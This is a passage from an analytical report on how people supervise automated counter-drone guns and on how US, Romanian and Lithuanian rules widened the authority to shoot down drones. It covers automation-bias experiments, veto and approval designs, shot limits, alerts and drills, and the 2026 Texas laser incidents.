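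Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects.

Hawley's is an expert's account of one weapon, without reaction times or error rates, and the crews were looking for missiles and aircraft, not small drones. He says his field can predict the kinds of mistakes people will make much better than the number. He does not oppose automatic fire. He thinks operators who approve each shot, or supervise too closely, could be overwhelmed in a saturation attack by ballistic missiles.

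### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested for it among 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's, practised five times and then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, an AI system or a human analyst recommended an identification, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer.

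They did so 23% of the time. After advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with some and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so a high rate of switching doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the machine too much.

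Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all trials in the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. In the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. Training may explain the difference, but the study could not prove it.

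Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably misleading, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if they had counted every trial with AI advice, including those where the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

The cadets' results are encouraging for per-target approval but less informative about a veto. The experiment tested whether people act on bad advice. A missed veto is a failure to act, which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they could not test. Their participants also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas someone supervising automatic guns usually sees the machine's label first. Experience may not help. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission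 than inexperienced ones.

Fatigue adds to the problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a simulated search for undersea threats in which tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. The automatic cues did not make even alert participants better at finding and classifying targets.

*GURU* (2026) describes a programme by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. Directing friendly aircraft is a different task from checking the targets that automatic guns have chosen, so work like this does not settle whether a supervisor could catch one wrong engagement among many correct ones.

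### Stopping one shot or withdrawing permission

A supervisor who is too slow to save one drone may still be able to stop the guns before they destroy the next. The supervisor has to know which track is wrong to veto a single shot, but needs only good reason to doubt that the guns are firing at the right targets to withdraw the whole permission. For example, the guns might be firing when nobody expects a raid, the friend-or-foe system might have failed, or a pilot might report that a drone has just vanished.

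Suppose five friendly quadcopters return by the wrong route and come within range of the guns 20 seconds apart. The guns destroy the first, and 30 seconds later the supervisor realises what is happening and takes the guns out of automatic mode. By then they have also destroyed the second quadcopter, but the other three survive. If the first aircraft had been a medical helicopter, stopping the guns then would not have saved anyone aboard.

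Withdrawing permission during a raid can also let more drones through. In the earlier example with 20 drones, three guns and one operator, switching to manual at the start of the raid would let through seven more. A supervisor who fears that result could wait until certain of a mistake, and by then the guns may have made several more mistakes. It would be easier to withdraw permission for one sector, or for one minute, than for the whole base.

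The supervisor then has to run the defence by hand, and Hawley's findings suggest that the switch to manual control would be slow and confused. A second operator with the manual controls ready would help.

Higher headquarters can also withdraw permission, but usually much later. It was only after the second shoot-down in 2003, 11 days after the first, that the U.S. Air Force required Patriot crews to ask permission before each engagement. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. Hawley considers it lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

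Withdrawing permission is probably a more realistic job for a supervisor than stopping a wrong engagement, because it requires less information and can still help if it comes half a minute late. This judgement is based on what each task demands and on Hawley's experience. None of the experiments described here compared the two.

### When approval becomes a reflex

The American delegation to the UN talks argued that an operator approving one target every ten seconds in a mass attack may stop thinking about each one. It is therefore unfair to compare a distracted supervisor with an operator who carefully judges every shot.

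Evidence from medicine suggests that this can happen even to professionals who handle one case at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

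Reports from war are harder to assess. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites accounts of officers who took as little as 20 seconds to approve an AI system's targets, mainly checking a demographic characteristic. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of approvals within seconds for Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes targets, were probably incorrect. They attribute its use to the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. Both cases involved decisions to target people, not incoming drones.

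If an operator who must approve each shot stops paying attention, the guns don't fire, which spares friendly drones but may let an attack drone through. Under a veto system, the guns keep firing when the supervisor is inattentive, so both attack drones and friendly drones are more likely to be destroyed.

Suppose the system marks a friendly drone as hostile. An operator who accepted the mistake as often as the cadets did would approve the shot about one time in 12. One who accepted it as often as the very experienced radiologists did would approve it more than half the time, though these are rough comparisons between very different tasks. A supervisor who isn't busy and has a minute to veto the shot might do as well as either operator, but a veto that comes eight seconds late can't stop it. In sudden or crowded attacks, requiring an operator's approval therefore protects friendly aircraft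 better than a veto does, even if the operator is careless, but it may let more attack drones reach the base.

### Shot limits and forced pauses

A commander can set the guns to stop after a certain number of engagements until the supervisor allows them to continue. If the supervisor is inattentive, the guns then hold fire, as they do when each target needs approval, but only after several engagements.

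Suppose the three guns, which each need 16 seconds per kill, must pause after every six engagements until the supervisor releases them, which takes five seconds. They destroy 12 drones in 80 seconds, compared with 15 if they never paused. If the system instead prompts the supervisor to renew permission after the first three engagements in each group of six, the supervisor has 16 seconds to answer before the guns reach the limit, and they don't have to pause if the answer comes in time. If nobody answers, they can fire on three more targets and then must stop.

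A pause in firing is useful only if everyone understands what will end it. After Patriot shot down the first friendly jet in 2003, commanders wanted a second look before each engagement, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When the system reported a ballistic missile, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers back to ready, meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the order allowed it to fire, and it destroyed a second friendly jet.

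Hawley adds that there was no ballistic missile. Radar interference had produced a false track, and the interceptor's seeker then found the jet. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A safer design would have had separate controls for preparing a launcher and releasing it to fire.

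Renewing permission can also become a reflex if the supervisor only has to press a button every half minute. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best designs against automation bias make people check the machine's output for themselves. For example, the system could require the supervisor to enter the number of friendly drones in the air, which means checking the flight list.

### Alerts for tracks that do not fit

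An alert can point the supervisor to the few tracks that need a person's judgement. It might flag a drone that is flying away from the base, moving much more slowly than the rest of the raid, or following a friendly route a few minutes late. The guns should hold fire on that track until someone approves the shot, while continuing to engage the others.

The number of alerts has to stay small. If each takes ten seconds to check, one supervisor can check 60 in ten minutes. In a raid of 200 drones, software that flags 5% of tracks produces ten alerts, which take less than two minutes to check. If it flags 30%, it produces 60, and the supervisor spends all ten minutes checking them. An attacker who learns the criteria can also make drones fly oddly to trigger alerts and delay the guns.

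Display design can save some of those seconds. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* recommends alerts that show how serious a problem is and how confident the system is, a single action to bring up a sensor's view of the target, and a display that removes clutter when many tracks appear. It also recommends showing how recent the data is, which could reveal a frozen friend-or-foe feed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that a system should make risky moments clear and give people no more to review than they can handle.

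Alerts will miss some mistakes. The neighbouring unit's fixed-wing drone in the timeline flies towards the base at the speed of an attack drone and sends no signal identifying it as friendly. Unless the software has that unit's flight plan, it has no basis for flagging the track.

### Drills in withdrawing permission

Crews can practise stopping the guns. An instructor could let simulated guns fire correctly for an hour, then send a friendly helicopter down the wrong lane or freeze the friend-or-foe display. The instructor would time how long the crew takes to stop the guns and then to resume approving shots by hand. Some drills should include false alarms during a simulated raid, so that crews also learn the danger of stopping too readily.

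Hawley wants training to use difficult cases, and the Army's inquiry criticised Patriot crews' training for relying on rote drills. Hawley also warns that simulators prepare people poorly for extreme situations, so a crew will probably be slower in a real attack than in a drill. Commanders have to make clear that nobody will be punished for stopping the guns in good faith, or crews may hesitate even if they have practised.

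The drill results can replace the invented times in the timeline. If a crew needs 25 seconds to stop the guns in nine drills out of ten, the display must show a drone flying at 115 miles an hour at least 0.8 miles before it comes within range. At the supply base, the drone would have to appear about 1.3 miles from the guns instead of one mile. If hills keep the radar from seeing that far, the commander can make the guns wait longer before firing, which gives attack drones more time to get close, or accept that the supervisor will probably not stop a single wrong shot.

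## Whether the limits stay narrow once they are granted

A commander who accepts that the supervisor will probably not stop an individual wrong shot is relying on the limits in the order, which protect people only while they stay narrow and somebody enforces them. Peacetime rules are a good place to check whether limits stay narrow, because regulators, legislators and journalists can watch a domestic base more closely than a battlefield. Since 2025, the United States and several European countries have given their forces more freedom to shoot down drones. The changes described here set the bounds within which an officer can write an order or decide on the spot, but none of them establishes a weapons-free zone.

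### The American guidance of December 2025

Section 130i of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, is the main statute for military drone defence inside the United States. Under it, the Secretary of Defense may authorise people to track a drone, take over its controls or use "reasonable force" to destroy it if it threatens a "covered" facility. The Secretary defines what counts as a threat, in consultation with the Secretary of Transportation. Bases that are not covered keep their right of self-defence.

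On 8 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed new guidance on using these powers, replacing about ten older memoranda. The Pentagon's fact sheet, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, sets out the changes. Commanders may now act beyond a base's fence line, treat unauthorised surveillance as a threat, and judge a drone on the "totality of circumstances". The department also "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria".

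Suppose a quadcopter hovers 400 yards outside the fence of an American air base and films the runway. Under the earlier policy, troops could not shoot down a drone near a base unless it posed a "direct threat", according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon gives base commanders more control on countering drones*. A drone outside the fence with a camera and no explosives would rarely have qualified. Under the new guidance, the filming can itself count as a threat. The commander considers everything known about the drone together, which might include the time of day, its course and whether a similar drone came last week.

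In air defence terms, the base is still at something like weapons tight, but the guidance widens what may count as a threat, so an officer can fire on more drones than before.

Limits can also widen when a restriction is deleted from a manual. In *Untangling the Spider's Web*, Cane and Liechty, both Air Force lawyers, note that earlier versions of a U.S. Air Force manual on small drones confined a base commander's authority to the base. The January 2025 version dropped that restriction without stating that the authority now reaches further. They read the deletion as an opening for wider authority, but stress that federal law still restricts what troops may do outside a base, including acting as police. The commander might be able to bring down the quadcopter but would usually need the local police to deal with its pilot.

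### What the Inspector General found

The old rules had serious faults. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, its Inspector General, visited ten installations and activities where drones had intruded and interviewed officials from 31 defence organisations. Its report, *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (20 January 2026), identified more than 20 policies, orders, manuals and checklists on drone defence at home, most of them secret and some contradicting one another.

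In May 2025 the Pentagon's policy office and the military services kept conflicting lists of the places covered. Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, where 75% of the world's F-35 pilots train, was not covered, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon broadens counter-drone authorities in bid to shore up vulnerable U.S. bases* (2026). A covered base still needed approval to operate counter-drone equipment, and had to buy and test it before applying. Each service ran the application differently, and officials within one service disagreed about which equipment the rules allowed. A large percentage of installations had no approval.

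A spokesman for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force did not dispute the findings but told DefenseScoop that some of the information was 18 months old. The Army Secretary accepted the Inspector General's recommendation for a single consolidated policy, but the recommendation was still open in January. In April the DoW Office of Inspector General opened a further inquiry, *Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), into how far the services had put the task force's policy into practice.

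These findings support the Pentagon's position, because the confusion mostly left bases unable to defend themselves. They also show a weakness in relying on limits for control. If two officials in the same service read a rule differently, one base may fire where another would not, and people at both bases will think they followed the rule.

### Trust in commanders

The Pentagon defends leaving the criteria open on grounds of speed and trust in the person at the scene. In June 2025 Ukraine hid more than 100 drones in lorries and launched them at bases deep inside Russia. A drone that takes off half a mile outside a fence and flies at 45 miles an hour reaches the fence in 40 seconds, so a commander who must wait for it to cross has little time left. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the task force, argued that unauthorised flights are a surveillance threat even before they reach the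 perimeter, Fletcher reported in Military Times. Bases also differ too much for one list to suit them all, and hostile pilots could learn from a published list how close they could come.

Commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their own bases, so the guidance does not leave every decision until a drone appears. A careful commander could set narrow limits on place, target and weapon in those procedures, as the supply base's order did. But because the Pentagon left the criteria open, another commander could write loose procedures and still comply.

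The argument against relying on a commander's overall impression is strongest where hostile drones are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 unauthorised drones fly near a base in a year and two of them are spying for an enemy. The commander judges nine in ten of the spying drones to be threats, but also one in ten of the harmless ones. If the base acted on these judgments, it would on average target 1.8 spying drones and 9.8 harmless ones, so more than four in five of its targets would be harmless. Over an American town, most unknown drones probably do belong to hobbyists, businesses or the police, though on a battlefield the proportions may be reversed.

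Such mistakes become more dangerous if bases use kinetic fire. Ross has said he wants "low-collateral kinetic interceptors" at every base in the United States, according to Task & Purpose, and some of those bases are close to cities and airports.

American courts also use the phrase "totality of circumstances" when they decide whether police had sufficient grounds to stop or search someone. A judge can review the officer's reasons afterwards and throw out the evidence, but nobody routinely reviews a commander's order to shoot down a drone in this way.

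### The laser on the Mexican border

Most public criticism in 2026 concerned coordination between agencies, after two incidents in Texas.

Late on 10 February the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace within ten nautical miles of a navigation beacon at El Paso, from the ground to 18,000 feet, according to DroneXL (2026). The closure was meant to last ten days, but the FAA lifted it after about eight hours. Airlines cancelled 14 flights and some medical evacuation flights had to take other routes, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The Transportation Secretary blamed an incursion by drug cartels' drones. Unnamed officials said instead that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had used an anti-drone laser, lent by the Pentagon, before the FAA had finished reviewing its safety. CBP had fired at what turned out to be Mylar balloons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon,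 FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026).

On 26 February soldiers used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports that the agencies, in a joint statement, called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was within military airspace. CBP had not told the military that it was flying the drone there, according to a preliminary internal report described in Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*.

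Both sides of the dispute over the El Paso operation could find support in section 130i. A Pentagon nominee told senators that the military did not need FAA approval for the operation and had coordinated for 14 months. Duckworth (2026), a Democratic senator, replied that the statute requires a risk-based assessment. She also asked three inspectors general for a joint investigation. Senator Maria Cantwell went further, writing in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that the first deployment "likely violated the law".

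The statute requires the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA before any action that might affect aviation safety, and to consult if the Transportation Secretary reports a danger to civil aviation. It does not expressly give the FAA a veto over the weapon, but it leaves the FAA's powers over airspace intact. The FAA used those powers to close the airspace over El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people. The head of the FAA told lawmakers in a closed briefing that the El Paso operation "was not well coordinated", Duckworth wrote.

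The two agencies then tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March. Testers fired it for several seconds at part of a retired Boeing 767 to see what damage it would do. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that an automatic shut-off would stop the laser from firing. At one point the laser shut itself off because it had picked up the signal of an unrelated aeroplane heading for Albuquerque, many miles away. The testers took a moment to work out why, but the error was on the side of safety.

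On 10 April the agencies announced a safety agreement. McNabb (2026), in *Counter-Drone Systems Begin to Shape Civil Airspace Rules*, describes it as "pre-approved operational use", meaning that forces on the border can use the laser under defined conditions without triggering an immediate airspace closure. The FAA (2026) does not use the term in its announcement, but confirms that the laser, with its safety controls, poses no undue risk to passenger aircraft and that the Pentagon will keep coordinating. Neither agency provided the text when DefenseScoop asked, so outsiders do not know the conditions, when they expire or who may suspend them.

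If McNabb's description is right, the agreement gives limited advance permission. It settles whether using the laser endangers airliners, but not whether a particular drone is hostile. The shut-off would have protected CBP's drone only if the drone was sending a signal that the laser could detect, which is unclear from the public accounts.

The method has since been used for much more than one laser. In November 2026 five departments agreed that the FAA would quickly assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and could restrict airspace if it wanted more protection, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). The departments did not publish that agreement either. An FAA official told Reuters that the agency had already approved more than 1,000 coordination requests and might clear some police systems within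 24 hours, according to UA.News' *US accelerates deployment of counter-drone systems*. Fast approval may mean that the FAA has already assessed the same equipment elsewhere. Cantwell worried that coordination would become "mere box-checking". The number of requests the FAA refused or changed would be better evidence of whether that has happened than the number it approved.

In October the FAA also banned unauthorised drone flights below 400 feet in a strip one nautical mile wide along the whole Mexican border. The ban makes an unknown drone there more suspicious, but it does not help soldiers recognise an authorised drone whose owner has forgotten to call.

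### Temporary approvals for equipment

The memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 provides for interim, conditional or time-limited approvals to field equipment, which are different from the time limits in a commander's order. According to ExecutiveGov, officials can let a base use a counter-drone system while the remaining paperwork is completed if tests show that the risk is low or manageable.

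Suppose the air base receives a 90-day interim approval for a net gun. Its guards may lawfully operate the gun for those 90 days, but whether they may fire it at the quadcopter outside the fence still depends on section 130i, the December guidance and the base's own procedures. When the approval expires, the base can no longer use the net gun, but the commander's authority over drones stays the same.

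Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrections mainly changed which lawyers receive completed legal reviews. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

This could still affect how often bases fire. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, so approving is easier, although officials also have reason to fear approving a weapon that later hurts someone. As more bases receive weapons, more commanders will have to apply the open criteria.

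### Romania and Lithuania

Russian drones crossed into several NATO countries in 2025, and some governments changed their laws in response. Romania and Lithuania made different changes.

Romania's parliament had passed a law on shooting down drones by September 2025, but the country lacked the rules to apply it. On 13 September Romanian F-16s followed a Russian drone that stayed in the country's airspace for about 50 minutes. The pilots did not fire, and the defence minister said they had considered the danger to people below. Later that month Romania's national defence council approved the missing rules, which let a military commander order the destruction of a drone but leave the decision on a crewed aircraft to the defence minister.

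The division matches the stakes, but it depends on knowing whether the radar shows a drone or a crewed aircraft. A Romanian commander who mistook a crewed aircraft for a drone, much as the Patriot crew mistook the Tornado for a missile, would order the shot on his own authority, without asking the minister.

Lithuania mostly changed which drones its forces may shoot down. In July 2025 two drones entered from Belarus, and one of them, carrying explosives, came down on a military training ground. On 23 September parliament authorised the army to shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace. The earlier rules had depended more on the danger the drone posed. Soldiers no longer have to work out from the ground whether a drone is armed. The new rule also covers smugglers' drones, which often carry cigarettes from Belarus, and falling bullets may be more dangerous than these drones.

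A Lithuanian officer can still choose not to shoot down a drone smuggling cigarettes, but a narrower rule would have protected people on the ground even when the officer judged badly.

### Who answers for a wrong shot

The table compares the five changes. Ordinary laws in Romania and Lithuania stay in force until parliament amends them.

| Change | Who set the limit | When it expires | Who reviews it | Who answers for an error |
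|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. guidance, December 2025 | The Defense Secretary | No published date, but the statute behind it ends on 31 December 2030 | Congress and the Inspector General | The commander, within the military. The government, for damage |
| Border laser agreement, April 2026 | The FAA and the Pentagon | Not published | The same two agencies | Unclear if several agencies are involved |
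| U.S. memorandum, autumn 2026 (equipment only) | The Defense Secretary | Interim approvals can have an end date | The counter-drone task force, for delays and denials | The commander, for any shot |
| Romanian rules, 2025 | Parliament and the defence council | When amended | Parliament and the courts | A commander for drones, the minister for crewed aircraft |
| Lithuanian law, 2025 | Parliament | When amended | Parliament and the courts | The armed forces |

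The American statute has the clearest end date, but Congress has already postponed earlier end dates for parts of the statute and widened its scope. The Inspector General listed nine kinds of mission that could make a site "covered", and the U.S. Code now lists eleven. One of the additions can cover any base closed to the public, if the Secretary certifies it as critical to national defence. An expiry date is still useful because it forces legislators to vote on whether to continue.

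Congress also requires the Pentagon to publish, at least once a year, how often it acted against drones, whether any of the drones was being used for something protected by the constitutional right to free speech, such as filming for a news report, and whether the military destroyed each one "properly or improperly". The first annual report was due in June 2026. Congress separately asked the task force to explain how each service interprets section 130i (McNabb, 2025, *NDAA FY 2026*). An answer would show whether the differences the Inspector General found have narrowed.

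People who lose property or suffer injury can claim compensation from the government under federal claims laws, but those laws generally do not cover harm from choices that officials had discretion to make. If a base's procedures forbid firing towards a road and a guard does so, an injured driver can point to the broken rule. If the commander only has to weigh the totality of circumstances, the government can more easily argue that the shot was a matter of judgement. The open criteria that help a commander act quickly may therefore make it harder for a victim to get compensation.

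They also make it harder to call a shot improper. The soldiers near Fort Hancock saw a drone they did not recognise in military airspace, and nobody had told them about a friendly flight. Under the December guidance they could reasonably claim to have acted properly, although they destroyed their own government's drone. A reviewer who looked only at the soldiers might find no fault and miss the agency's failure to announce its flight. Base procedures could partly solve this by naming who must check for friendly flights before anyone fires. A reviewer could then establish whether that person checked.
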